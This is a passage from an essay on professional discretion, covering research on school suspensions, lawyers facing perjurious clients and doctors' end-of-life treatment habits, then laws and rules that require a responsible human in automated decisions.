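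The Daily Signal's *Do Student Suspensions Really Cause a ‘School-to-Prison Pipeline’?* argues that students' own problems may cause both their suspensions and their later troubles, and that suspension might even have reduced the damage. This is a good objection to comparing suspended students with their classmates, but Bacher-Hicks and colleagues compared students by the school the district assigned them to. A more serious difficulty is that strict schools may differ in other ways. The economists found that strictness predicted later arrests, while a school's test-score gains and staff turnover did not, and that suspensions rose when a strict principal arrived. But a strict principal might also call the police more readily, which could account for some of the arrests.

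The figures also cover everyone at a strict school, including students who were never in trouble, so they do not show how a suspension affects the student who receives it. They do give some evidence about the students whom strictness is supposed to protect. White boys at stricter schools scored slightly higher on tests, by 0.06 standard deviations, perhaps because their classrooms were quieter, but their arrests rose by 4.9 per 100. Across all students, strictness had no clear effect on achievement. The economists suggest that the lessons suspended students missed may have cancelled out their classmates' gains.

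### Whether removal helps those who stay

A suspension removes a student for days, while the children in the Florida study spent years with their disruptive classmates. Permanent exclusion might therefore help the class more than suspension does. Dorsett and colleagues tested this with the records of more than two million pupils in English secondary schools. Schools that exclude many pupils may have worse problems to start with, so the researchers looked at places in alternative provision, the separate schools and units that take many excluded pupils. When neighbouring schools fill those places, a school excludes fewer pupils, for reasons largely unrelated to its own classrooms.

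The pupils who stayed did worse after an exclusion. One more exclusion per 1,000 pupils in Year 9, at age 13 or 14, lowered their English scores at 16 by 0.044 standard deviations and their maths scores by 0.024. It also raised the share who were out of work, education and training at 21 by 0.6 percentage points. Exclusions a year earlier slightly lowered maths scores but improved disadvantaged pupils' chances of employment.

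Dorsett and colleagues found that classmates did worse when a pupil was removed in Year 9, and they conclude that removal at that stage often comes too late, after years of disruption. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their method, which compared year groups in which a pupil left with similar ones in which the pupil stayed because alternative provision was full. Both groups had lived through the earlier disruption, so it could explain why removal didn't help classmates, but not why they did worse. Perhaps an exclusion unsettles the pupils who remain, or perhaps the comparison picks up some other difference between the groups. Classmates did no worse, and may even have done better, when the excluded pupil had one of the longest records of suspension, roughly the top 5%. The study therefore gives some support to excluding the most disruptive pupils, but very little to excluding borderline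 ones.

Research on American suspensions is just as mixed. According to Dorsett and colleagues, Pope and Zuo found that higher suspension rates in Los Angeles brought small gains to other students and large losses to the suspended ones.

### How much one child may lose for the others

Results like those from Los Angeles put a dollar value on both harms, but they do not settle how much of one child's future a school may give up for the sake of the others. Suppose that excluding a student for a year would cost that student $60,000 in future earnings (an invented figure) and save the rest of the class $80,000 (the Florida estimate). If the school simply compares the totals, it should exclude the student. But the student would lose $60,000 to spare each classmate a loss of about $3,300, and many people would count one large loss to a struggling child more heavily than the same sum spread over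 24 others. The two sides balance if the student's loss counts 1.33 times as heavily, and the student should stay if it counts twice as heavily. Better research could correct either dollar figure, but it could not determine how heavily to count the student's loss.

Billings and Hoekstra, in *Schools, Neighborhoods, and the Long-Run Effect of Crime-Prone Peers*, found that a rise of five percentage points in the share of schoolmates with an arrested parent increased students' own arrest rates at ages 19 to 21 by 6.5%. Researchers can therefore measure harm to classmates in arrests, as they can the harm of a strict school, but using the same unit for both doesn't settle who should bear the harm.

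This makes the teacher's conflict different from those Wendel and Chang discuss. Loyalty and honesty may be too unlike to rank, whereas here the same goods are at stake for different children. A utilitarian would again go by the larger total, but fairness seems to matter separately. A school that excluded a well-behaved deaf child because repeating instructions slowed the others down would be treating that child unjustly, even if doing so produced the larger total. Fairness also depends partly on things that neither the Florida nor the Charlotte study measured, such as whether the student could have behaved differently. Kate's outbursts come from an illness, so her claim to stay is closer to the deaf child's than to a bully's.

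Ms. Brown also can't learn much about Kate from averages. A program that learned to recognize the signs of an outburst might spare Kate some needless removals. But as with a better lie detector for lawyers, someone would still have to decide how strong the signs must be before acting on them.

### Support, short removals and restorative meetings

Teachers can often avoid choosing between the student and the class. Ms. Brown might give Kate a quiet job, or agree with her on a signal that lets her leave the room with an adult and return when she is calm. If that worked, Kate would miss ten minutes and the others would finish their debate.

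A short removal does less harm than a long one, but it may still do some. A Philadelphia study, described in Education Next's *How School Suspensions Affect Student Achievement*, found that out-of-school suspension lowered students' achievement in the year it happened, even when the offence was only swearing or general disruption. It found no evidence of a further effect the next year. That is mildly reassuring about test scores, although the Charlotte results suggest that scores may not reflect the worst of the harm.

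Simply telling teachers to suspend fewer students can backfire. In *From Retributive to Restorative*, Adukia, Feigenberg and Momeni (2025) compare Los Angeles and New York. Los Angeles cut suspensions without giving teachers other ways to deal with misbehaviour, and students' results fell while absences and teacher turnover rose. New York also restricted suspensions but tried to change how its schools responded to misbehaviour, and students did better.

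Restorative practices are the alternative to suspension that researchers have tested most directly. If one student hits another, a staff member might first talk with each of them, then bring them and any bystanders together in a "peace circle". Each explains what happened and what harm it did, and together they look for a fitting consequence, such as an apology, an anger-management workshop or a written account of how to handle the situation better. The victim can refuse to take part. The offender has to do more than during a few days' suspension, and the injured student can say what would put things right.

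Chicago began introducing these practices in its public high schools in the 2013–14 school year, and 73 schools eventually adopted them. Adukia and colleagues compared changes in those schools with changes in schools that had not adopted the practices at the time. Out-of-school suspensions fell by 17.8% and student arrests by 18.8%. Staff had instructions to suspend less, so suspensions could have fallen without behaviour improving. But arrests away from school also fell, by about 15%, and principals had no authority over the police who made them. Average test scores did not change significantly, and the data rule out all but very small declines. They also looked at students who were unlikely to be suspended but had many classmates who were likely to be. They found no sign that these students learned less, though the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a meaningful loss.

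Chicago did not choose the participating schools at random, and their students' views of school life may already have been improving. Randomized trials have been less encouraging. In Maine, 7 of 13 middle schools received restorative training, and Adukia and colleagues report that students there noticed no significant difference in their schools. In Pittsburgh, the RAND Corporation assigned 22 of 44 schools to the restorative approach, and suspensions fell but arrests did not. The Chicago training was more intensive, which may explain part of the difference in results.

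Chalkbeat's *Major new study finds restorative justice led to safer schools* (2019) describes restorative justice in a difficult classroom. Students talked over one another as they shared the high and low points of their week, and when the teacher shared her low point, one student yelled, "I thought your low point would be teaching us every day." Teachers in the Pittsburgh schools that adopted the approach nonetheless reported that their schools felt safer. Black students spent fewer days suspended, but their test scores fell. A school board considering these results would have to decide whether the safer schools and the extra days in class were worth the lower scores.

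## How professionals use their discretion: surveys and records

In Charlotte, school boundaries determined whether a student attended a strict school or a lenient one. Within any school, the outcome may also depend on which teacher is present. Patients and clients are in a similar position, since they seldom know how their doctor or lawyer tends to decide.

Discretion exists to let professionals treat different cases differently, so varied outcomes are not in themselves a fault. Suppose two doctors each see Helen, the leukaemia patient, and George, who has the same disease and prognosis but wants every chance of living longer. If both doctors advise Helen to go home and George to have chemotherapy, their advice varies with the patient. If one doctor recommends chemotherapy to both patients and the other advises both to go home, the advice varies with the doctor. Half the recommendations are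 for chemotherapy in either case, so a hospital that counted only totals could not tell the two patterns apart.

To separate the effect of the case from the effect of the person deciding it, researchers need to give the same case to different professionals. They can do this with a vignette, a short written description of an imaginary case, but they learn only what people say they would do. Records show what people really did, but no two real cases are quite alike, and a doctor with unusual results may have unusual patients.

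### Lawyers and the lying client

The evidence about lawyers is thin. *Obstacles to the study of lawyer client interaction*, which covered research up to the late 1970s, contrasted the many studies of doctors and patients with the very few of lawyers and clients. Social scientists had begun to examine lawyers' work only about fifteen years earlier, and none of the early studies it listed had focused on observing lawyers with clients. Confidentiality probably makes such research harder, because few clients would admit to planning a lie in front of a researcher.

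Reichstein's *Criminal Law Practitioner's Dilemma* (1970) surveyed lawyers' opinions about clients who intend to commit perjury. The survey is a poor guide to what lawyers would do now because it came before the American Bar Association adopted the Model Rules in 1983 and before *Nix v. Whiteside*.

MacCarthy and Mejia (1984), in *The Perjurious Client Question*, describe a training session for criminal defence lawyers where the question of perjurious clients came up by accident. About fifteen exceptionally experienced lawyers from the teaching staff were there. Only two would look up, and they gave opposite answers. MacCarthy and Mejia, who had both worked for the federal defender programme in northern Illinois, thought practitioners were afraid of the question because every available answer risked angering the client, the court or their colleagues.

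This is an anecdote, and lawyers who stay silent in front of colleagues may still have a settled practice. The rules at the time also gave lawyers little guidance. Only eight states had adopted the new Model Rules. As MacCarthy and Mejia read the older Model Code, a lawyer who learned from the client of a planned lie could neither reveal it nor help present it, and the Code had no guidance on what to do instead.

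More recently, *Perjury by the Criminal Defendant* (Tague, 2019) compared lawyers in Australia and the United States. It describes three defendants. The first admits to his lawyer, after a disastrous cross-examination, that he lied in his earlier answers. The second is innocent but plans to deny that he was near the scene of a robbery, because he fears the truth would support the victim's mistaken identification of him. The third tells a story so ridiculous that his own lawyer, if she were on the jury, would urge the other jurors to convict without discussion. In at least the first two cases, American lawyers generally reject the Australian response but disagree about what to do instead.

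The innocent liar is the hardest of the three cases for anyone who thinks candour always serves justice. His lie might lead the jury to the right verdict, but a lawyer who knows about it has the same duty not to mislead the court.

Tague links the difference between the countries to different models of advocacy, so individual lawyers do not explain it. The disagreement among Americans is harder to interpret. A lawyer in the District of Columbia may let a client give false testimony in narrative form where a lawyer elsewhere would have to tell the judge, so the answer there depends on the local rule. To find out how much the answer depends on the lawyer, a researcher would have to give the same case to many lawyers who work under the same rule.

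*The Truth, the Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth* reports how 21 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers answered ten questions about ethics at trial. It concludes that whatever a trial lawyer decides to do, somebody will call it "perfectly OK". The defence lawyers were among the best known in their state and the prosecutors all held supervisory positions, so inexperience cannot explain why the respondents disagreed. The sample is too small to estimate how common each view is.

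In Taiwan, the rules require much less of lawyers. In *Confidentiality vs. Duty of Candor*, Chung (2010) concluded from interviews with judges, prosecutors and lawyers that the duty of candour there was "very low". A lawyer met this duty by not inducing anyone to commit perjury and not illegally destroying or hiding documents, and had no obligation to report a client's fraud on the court. A lawyer who kept quiet about a client's lie was therefore following the local standard rather than a personal view. Chung thought the standard too weak, citing a scandal in which judges had taken bribes from criminal defendants, and proposed a duty to disclose much like the American one.

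The best figures are on a related problem, whether lawyers will lie for a client in a negotiation. In *Doing the Right Thing*, Hinshaw and Alberts (2011) gave 734 lawyers in Arizona and Missouri the same hypothetical case. The client's former girlfriend had hidden from him that she had a fatal sexually transmitted disease, and he then asked his lawyer to do something improper. About 30% were willing to lie for him about a material fact, which the Model Rules forbid.

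Lawyers may behave better in front of a judge than in a private negotiation, so that percentage is not a reliable estimate for perjury. But the case was the same for everyone and the rule was clear, so the differences came largely from the lawyers. A determined client could exploit those differences. If 30% of lawyers will lie, a client who approaches three at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one who will. The other party to the negotiation has no say in which lawyer the client chooses.

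### Doctors: cowboys and comforters

Research on doctors is much stronger. In 2014, Medicare, the American public insurance programme that covers most people over 65, spent nearly twice as much per person in some regions as in others, after economists adjusted for local prices. Differences in illness and poverty do not seem to explain the gap. Patients' wishes might explain it, if people in Miami, where doctors treat intensively, want more treatment than people in Minneapolis, where doctors do not.

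For *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) surveyed both doctors and patients. They sent doctors vignettes about two patients, aged 75 and 85, with the most severe class of heart failure, which causes symptoms even at rest. Both were already taking as much medication as could help them, and either might have had a 50% chance of dying within a year. Cardiologists rated how often they would recommend each of several treatments, from "never" to "always/almost always". Primary care doctors answered similar questions about the older patient only.

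The economists then defined two types of doctor. A "cowboy" would recommend at least one intensive treatment, such as a pacemaker or a stay in intensive care, most of the time or more often. A "comforter" would discuss palliative care at least that often. Cardiologists counted as either type only if they answered that way for both patients. Among the 985 doctors in the main analysis, 24% were cowboys and 37% were comforters. About 8% were both, since a doctor can recommend a pacemaker and also discuss palliative care.

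A separate survey asked Medicare patients whether they would accept a respirator if it kept them alive for another week or another month. It asked whether they would take drugs that made them feel better but might shorten their lives, if they felt bad all the time. It also asked whether they would want a heart test or a visit to a cardiologist that their own doctor thought unnecessary, and 73% wanted the test.

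The economists averaged the answers in each of 74 regions and compared each average with what Medicare had spent there on patients in their last two years of life.

| Survey answers used | Share of regional variation in spending explained |
|---|---|
| Doctors: cowboys and comforters | 36% |
| Doctors: cowboys, comforters and frequency of follow-up visits | 62% |
| Patients' preferences only | 20% |
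| All doctors' and patients' answers | 66% |

Real patients' preferences explained very little of the regional differences in spending once the economists accounted for how local doctors would treat these imaginary patients. A region with 15 percentage points more cowboys spent about 12% more on patients near the end of life. Cutler and colleagues estimate that end-of-life spending in these regions would be 35% lower if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all doctors followed the guidelines on follow-up visits. They call this calculation conjectural, and it assumes that changing doctors' beliefs would change spending as much as the regional comparison suggests.

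Among 560,392 people who had heart attacks, those in regions with more cowboys were no more likely to survive for a year. This suggests that cowboys do not spend more because they are more skilled and can help patients whom other doctors cannot. Money does not seem to be the main reason either. Only 9% of doctors said that financial incentives at their practice had led them to intervene at least sometimes in the past year, though doctors may be reluctant to admit this. By comparison, 38% said they had intervened because a colleague expected it. Doctors in practices of one or two people were more likely to be cowboys than those in larger groups.

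Local habit probably matters too. According to Cutler and colleagues, Molitor found that cardiologists who moved to a more or less aggressive region changed their practice to fit in. This complicates Wendel's view that professional tradition gives people good reasons for hard choices, because a tradition of intensive treatment can survive even where patients neither especially want it nor live longer because of it.

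The study probably understates the influence of patients, because errors in measuring preferences make them look less important than they are. It had only about 20 patients' answers for each region, and most of those patients were imagining a situation they had never faced. In an earlier study of Medicare patients who moved, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams attributed about half of the regional difference in spending to patients and half to the places where they lived. The patients' half may reflect more than their wishes.

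Regional averages also cannot show whether any particular patient got the care they wanted. If a doctor sent George home and gave Helen chemotherapy when each wanted the opposite, the regional average would be the same as if both had got their wish. The surveys are about twenty years old, so some of these doctors' habits may have changed.

Much of the variation comes from disagreement about facts rather than values. The guidelines of the time advised against an implanted defibrillator for patients with such severe heart failure, and Medicare would not pay for one, because the risks outweighed the benefits for the average patient. Yet 62% of cardiologists would have recommended it to the 75-year-old at least most of the time. Cutler and colleagues attribute such answers mainly to differing beliefs about how well treatments work. The Susskinds' argument applies directly to this kind of disagreement,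 since better evidence or a better system for using it could correct the mistake.

By contrast, only 29% of cardiologists would usually have discussed palliative care with the 75-year-old, who was in serious danger of dying within a year. A doctor who never raises the subject will not find out whether the patient would give up some time for some comfort, and so settles the conflict between a longer life and a better one by default.

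### The teachers who send students out

Teachers in many American schools can send a misbehaving student to the office with a form called an office discipline referral. An administrator may then suspend the student. Most records show only the punishment, but Liu, Penner and Gao (2023), in *Troublemakers?*, obtained four years of data from a large Californian school district that also recorded which teacher made each referral. Their sample contained 75,229 referrals by 2,928 teachers.

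Most of these teachers used the power sparingly. According to Brookings' *Disciplinary referrals teachers and the sources of racial disciplinary disproportionalities*, about half made five or fewer referrals a year, while the top 5% made more than 45. The University of Maryland's *Discouraging Math* reports that this small group made nearly 35% of all referrals, with each teacher making about one every four days.

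The same teachers doubled the gaps in referrals between Black and white students and between Hispanic and white students, so roughly half of each gap came from one in twenty of the teachers who referred anybody. Most of the increase came from referrals for defiance and for offences against other people, such as rudeness, where a teacher has to judge what a remark or a look meant. These referrals depend much more on interpretation than a referral for having a weapon in a bag. Only part of the increase carried over into suspensions.

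Liu and colleagues used records of real classrooms, so they could not give every teacher the same students. A teacher who makes 60 referrals a year may be quick to take offence or may have an unusually difficult class. Frequent referrers' schools and their own characteristics each seemed to explain some of their behaviour. Teachers early in their careers were more likely to refer frequently, but that fits either explanation, because a new teacher may have both less skill and harder classes.

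Liu and colleagues also discuss studies that come closer to holding the case fixed by comparing students involved in the same incident. These studies found that Black students received harsher punishments than white students. Two students in a fight may not be equally to blame, but this would explain the pattern only if the Black students were consistently more to blame.

Even the same teacher may be inconsistent. McIntosh and colleagues use the term "vulnerable decision points" for moments when teachers under stress are more likely to fall back on unconscious bias. These include certain times of day and incidents open to interpretation. A teacher might ignore a student's remark at nine in the morning but send the student to the office for the same remark at two in the afternoon, even though neither the student's conduct nor the teacher's considered view of what matters is different.

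In North Carolina, Holt and colleagues found that more punitive teachers worsened academic and behavioural results even for students they had not referred, which counts against the argument that frequent referrals protect the rest of the class. They also found that teachers with more racial bias in their referrals lowered Black students' achievement and attendance but not white students'.

### How much variation discretion can excuse

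Defenders of discretion should expect professionals to differ, because if some value conflicts have no single right answer, two conscientious people can decide the same case differently. Lady Hale allowed for this in David James's case when she wrote that appeal courts should be very slow to call a judge's decision on such a sensitive matter wrong. The two defence lawyers who gave opposite answers at the training session may both have been reasonable. If everyone in a profession answered a question like that the same way, the reason might only be that somebody had imposed the answer.

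In the study of heart doctors, guidelines recommended a check-up every 4 to 12 months for a patient with stable, well-controlled angina. About 77% of the cardiologists chose an interval within that range, and patients have little reason to complain if one doctor prefers six months and another prefers ten. But 21% wanted to see the patient more often than every four months. Reasonable disagreement cannot excuse choices outside the reasonable range, nor can it excuse the unsuitable defibrillators or the lawyers who were willing to lie.

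Some choices within the reasonable range are also a problem, because they may not be the professional's to make. Going home and having more chemotherapy might both be reasonable for someone in Helen's condition. Since both goods at stake are hers, the choice should follow her view of them, and it is wrong for it to follow her doctor's instead, even though either option would be reasonable. Lawyers and teachers have a better excuse for following their own views, because they also owe duties to a court or a class, so some of the variation in their choices will come from who is deciding.

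Race is a harder problem for the defence of discretion, because a series of decisions can be unjust even when each one looks acceptable. Suppose a teacher deals with 40 equally minor acts of defiance in a year, half by Black students and half by white students. In each case, a reasonable teacher could either refer the student or let the act pass. If the teacher makes referrals for 15 of the acts by Black students and 5 of those by white students, the overall pattern is indefensible even though each of the 40 decisions is defensible on its own.

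This also limits what answerability can achieve. If a principal asked the teacher to justify any one of those referrals, the teacher would give a plausible reason and might sincerely believe it. The principal would have to compare many decisions to see the problem, as Liu and colleagues did. They suggest that districts concentrate support on the most frequent referrers. Halving that group's referrals would reduce the district's total by about 17% without any change by most teachers.

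Such a remedy lets teachers keep their discretion but depends on a record of who used it and how. Lawyers leave no comparable record when they decide that they do not actually know a client is lying.

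## Laws and professional rules that require a responsible human

Professionals use their discretion unevenly, but many laws and rules on automated decisions still require a human somewhere in the process. These requirements seem to be good evidence for Pasquale's second claim, that societies insist on a human who answers directly for conflicts of values. The strength of that evidence depends on what the human has to do.

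Suppose an insurer's program recommends refusing to pay for a patient's scan. The law might require a doctor to read the patient's record and make the decision. It might let the program refuse, and require a doctor to review the case only if the patient complains. It might require a doctor to sign every refusal, which a busy doctor could do without reading any of them. Or it might let the program refuse on its own but make a doctor liable for its mistakes. Every version has a responsible human, but only the first assures the patient that someone has weighed the case.

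### General law in Europe

The best-known right of this kind is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorizes. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people are still entitled to human review on request after the automated decision, and they can give their side and contest the result.

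The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, since an organization might ask an employee to approve whatever the program recommends. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

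The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the digital rights group EDRi, objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation simply because its business model depended on it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position when The Paypers published *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree.

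The UK has already relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output in any particular case, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But nobody has to make each decision personally. A college that used a program to mark exams would need someone who could reject a mark,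 but that person would not have to read every paper.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due in August 2026 for systems used in education. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

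The duties will also not apply to many older systems. A private college that buys its marking program in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the duties, as long as nobody significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organizations once had to ensure that employees knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures that support such learning.

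### Doctors and therapists

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health plans to use software to help judge whether treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

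If Helen's insurer received a request to pay for her chemotherapy, the law would let software approve it but would require a qualified human to deny it. This rule makes sense as protection against wrongful denials. It has little to do with value conflicts, since a request can raise a hard choice between a longer life and a better one whether or not the insurer pays.

An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would, and they must review and approve any treatment plan the AI produces. They can use AI for scheduling, billing and, in many cases, notes, but they need the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes a session. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation.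 The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials.

Freidson's account of the professions is a reason for caution about treating such laws as evidence of what society insists on. He thought professions obtain protected work by persuading the state that they deserve it, and the California Medical Association, which represents the state's physicians, sponsored SB 1120. Patients may well agree with the physicians about insurers, but a law a profession asked for is weaker evidence than one the public demanded.

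### Lawyers and head teachers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers can use the tools for research and drafting, but they must understand the tools' limits and check the results. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a long contract may need to check less if tests on similar contracts have shown the tool to be reliable. The opinion also warns lawyers not to rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims, because those tasks call for a lawyer's own judgment. The opinion is only guidance, since state courts make the binding rules.

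The English High Court took a similar view in *Ayinde* in June 2025. The judgment covered two cases in which lawyers had cited court decisions that did not exist. In one, a junior barrister cited five fake cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI, and the judges concluded that she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and not told the truth about it. In the other, 18 of the 45 cases cited in a claim for about £89 million did not exist. The client had done the research himself using AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

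The client accepted the blame, but the court still held the solicitor responsible. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that others might face proceedings for contempt of court. It also said that heads of barristers' chambers and managers of law firms must take practical steps to prevent such mistakes. The judges required a human to check a legal argument, though they did not say a human must write it, and they held the licensed lawyer responsible for it regardless of who or what had written it.

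Under the Education Act 2002, only a head teacher, or someone acting as head, may exclude a pupil from a state school in England. Government guidance allows permanent exclusion only for a serious breach or persistent breaches of the behaviour policy, and only if the head also concludes that letting the pupil stay would seriously harm the education or welfare of the pupil or others. The head should hear the pupil's side first. A head who excluded every pupil who brought in a knife, without considering the circumstances, would therefore risk losing a challenge.

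The school's governors then review every permanent exclusion. If they uphold it, the parents can go to an independent panel, which can quash the decision and tell the governors to reconsider but cannot reinstate the pupil. The head can take advice from colleagues or a program. This rule comes closer than the others to what Pasquale describes, though Parliament did not write it with AI in mind, because one identifiable person has to choose between the interests of a pupil and those of the rest of the school and then explain the decision to people who can challenge it.

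| Rule | What a human must do | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually review the decision if the person asks | Decide first, where an exception applies |
| EU AI Act (from 2027 or 2028) | Oversee the system and be able to reject its output | Recommend or decide |
| California, SB 1120 | Decide every refusal based on medical need | Approve treatment |
| Illinois, AI therapy law | Conduct therapy and approve treatment plans | Help with administration and notes |
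| ABA Opinion 512 and *Ayinde* | Check the work and answer for it | Research and draft |
| School exclusion in England | Decide, then review | Advise |

These rules all require more than a signature, although a careless professional could reduce several of them to one. They also apply whether or not values conflict. Article 22 covers decisions with serious effects, SB 1120 covers refusals, and the Illinois law covers a kind of service. In California, for example, an insurer's physician must personally make the decision to refuse a scan even when everyone agrees it would be useless. The rules therefore show that legislators often want a human involved when the stakes are high, but not that they share Pasquale's reason for wanting one.

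### Why require a human at all?

The most familiar reason for requiring a responsible human is that someone should be able to answer for the decision. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 American practitioners and researchers, two of them in law. One of the two recalled that probation officers and other experts used to testify about the risk that a defendant would reoffend, and the defence could cross-examine them. Now the defence may get only a computer-generated score, which it cannot cross-examine. If the aim is to have someone answer for the decision, that person has to know enough about it to give reasons, which a doctor who signed a program's refusal without reading it could not do.

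Licensed professionals also risk losing their licences. The solicitor in *Ayinde* had a career at risk, which is a strong reason to check citations in future. A regulator can also withdraw a company's licence, so this threat does not always require an individual.

Compensation needs a human even less, since an insured company can usually pay an injured patient. Some AI suppliers promise to cover a law firm's losses from a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer still has to explain those errors. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees pointed out that the client will regard the lawyer as "the sole responsible party" regardless.

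Some rules are meant to give people someone to appeal to. That is a good reason to have a human review decisions, but not to have a human make them in the first place. If a program marks a student's exam wrongly, the student needs a teacher who can change the mark, but gains little from having the teacher also mark the exams that nobody disputes.

Requiring a human to decide can also show how serious a choice is. A school that lets only its head exclude pupils treats exclusion as too serious for a junior teacher or an office procedure. *Trust Me*, an essay on legal ethics, similarly proposes that lawyers can help clients bear the weight of a hard decision by feeling some of the responsibility for it. It distinguishes this feeling from liability and suggests that at least some clients will value it. Regulators can hardly require a lawyer to feel responsible for a client's choice, though they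 can discipline one who fails to check a citation. Whether the person served has a moral right to a human decision is a separate question from whether the law provides one.

### Blame without control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a difficulty for all such rules in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have predicted and controlled it. A manufacturer that fits a faulty brake can be blamed because it should have known about the fault. But a machine that keeps learning after it is sold may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias argued that blaming either of them would be unjust, so society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

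Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, report a medical example from the legal scholar Sundholm. A program detects an eye disease from retinal images far better than most physicians. Its overall accuracy keeps improving as it analyzes more cases, but it becomes worse at recognizing one variation of the disease and misdiagnoses a patient who has it. The developers did not intend the change, and a physician who had seen the program outperform colleagues for years would have had little reason to doubt it.

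The gap is about blame rather than money, because a legislature can make the developer pay for the patient's injury even if nobody is proved to be at fault. It exists only where no reasonable check would have caught the error. There was no gap in *Ayinde*, since anyone could have looked up the cited cases and found them missing. Some accidents in ordinary medicine are nobody's fault either.

Legislators can close a gap in responsibility by naming a responsible human in advance, but that may put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which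 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane manually. They made serious mistakes, but accounts that focused on those mistakes gave less attention to how the automated system had left them unprepared.

A physician who must approve or reject an insurer's proposed refusals could end up in the same position. If a program recommends 400 refusals a day and one physician must rule on all of them in eight hours, each patient gets 72 seconds. The law can require the physician to make the decision, but the employer sets the workload, and the physician's name will be on any refusal that proves disastrous.

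In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared the tasks they assign to people with research on how people perform. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They often fail to notice an algorithm's errors, and they may also overrule it when it is right. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a poor system seem safe enough to adopt, and it lets the agency and the developer shift responsibility to frontline staff.

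This is a serious objection to the AI Act's approach. The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but someone can know about a bias and still have it. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. His argument does not apply to every rule that requires a human. A head teacher who interviews a pupil and then decides, for example, is not overseeing an algorithm. The objection is strongest when a machine decides first and the human has neither the time nor the information to disagree.

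### Physicians who expect to take the blame

Mansi and Riedl asked ten American physicians, ranging from second-year residents to experienced clinicians, to imagine using a program that recommended drugs and doses. One said of prescribing a drug, "it's still 100% on me." That physician would feel safer after talking to a specialist and recording the conversation, because the notes could later show that the decision met professional standards. Others did not know whether recording an AI's advice would protect them or be used against them.

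*It's still 100% on me*, a larger study by Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), draws on 19 interviews. Ten of these appear to come from the earlier study, so the two studies probably cover 19 physicians in total. All the physicians felt responsible for checking the program's recommendations against their own training and knowledge of the patient. "It's my license that's on the line, not the AI's," one said.

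Much of their worry was about small actions on a screen. American physicians already have to click on certain safety warnings before they prescribe a dangerous drug, and the click is recorded. They could not tell whether opening an AI's explanation would count in the same way. Fear of liability could also discourage reports that would make the program safer. One physician wanted to tick a box to help the program improve but feared what a lawyer might make of it after a bad outcome. Another noticed that the program might leave out a side effect, and asked whether a physician who spotted the omission had a duty to warn colleagues. This physician did not want to be liable for the system's errors, and would have emailed the medical director instead of using the program's feedback button.

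Holding physicians liable could also make them ignore good advice. Mansi and Riedl found that most of the physicians they interviewed would disregard the AI's recommendation if it differed from their own judgment, because following it might expose them to more liability. Nine of the ten would look at the patient's information and consult other medical guidance before using the AI as a final check. That order protects their independence. But if they reject every recommendation they disagree with, the AI cannot correct their mistakes, and a patient may get a worse drug because the physician would be held responsible for the choice.

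At the same time, all ten worried that physicians would rely on the program too much. One admitted that on a busy day it would be tempting "to just like, not have to think about things anymore". Liability gives physicians a reason to think but no extra time to do it. One of Yu and Talwalkar's medical interviewees would not want to take orders from an algorithm if liable for a patient and paying for expensive malpractice insurance, "unless they're going to take the liability away".

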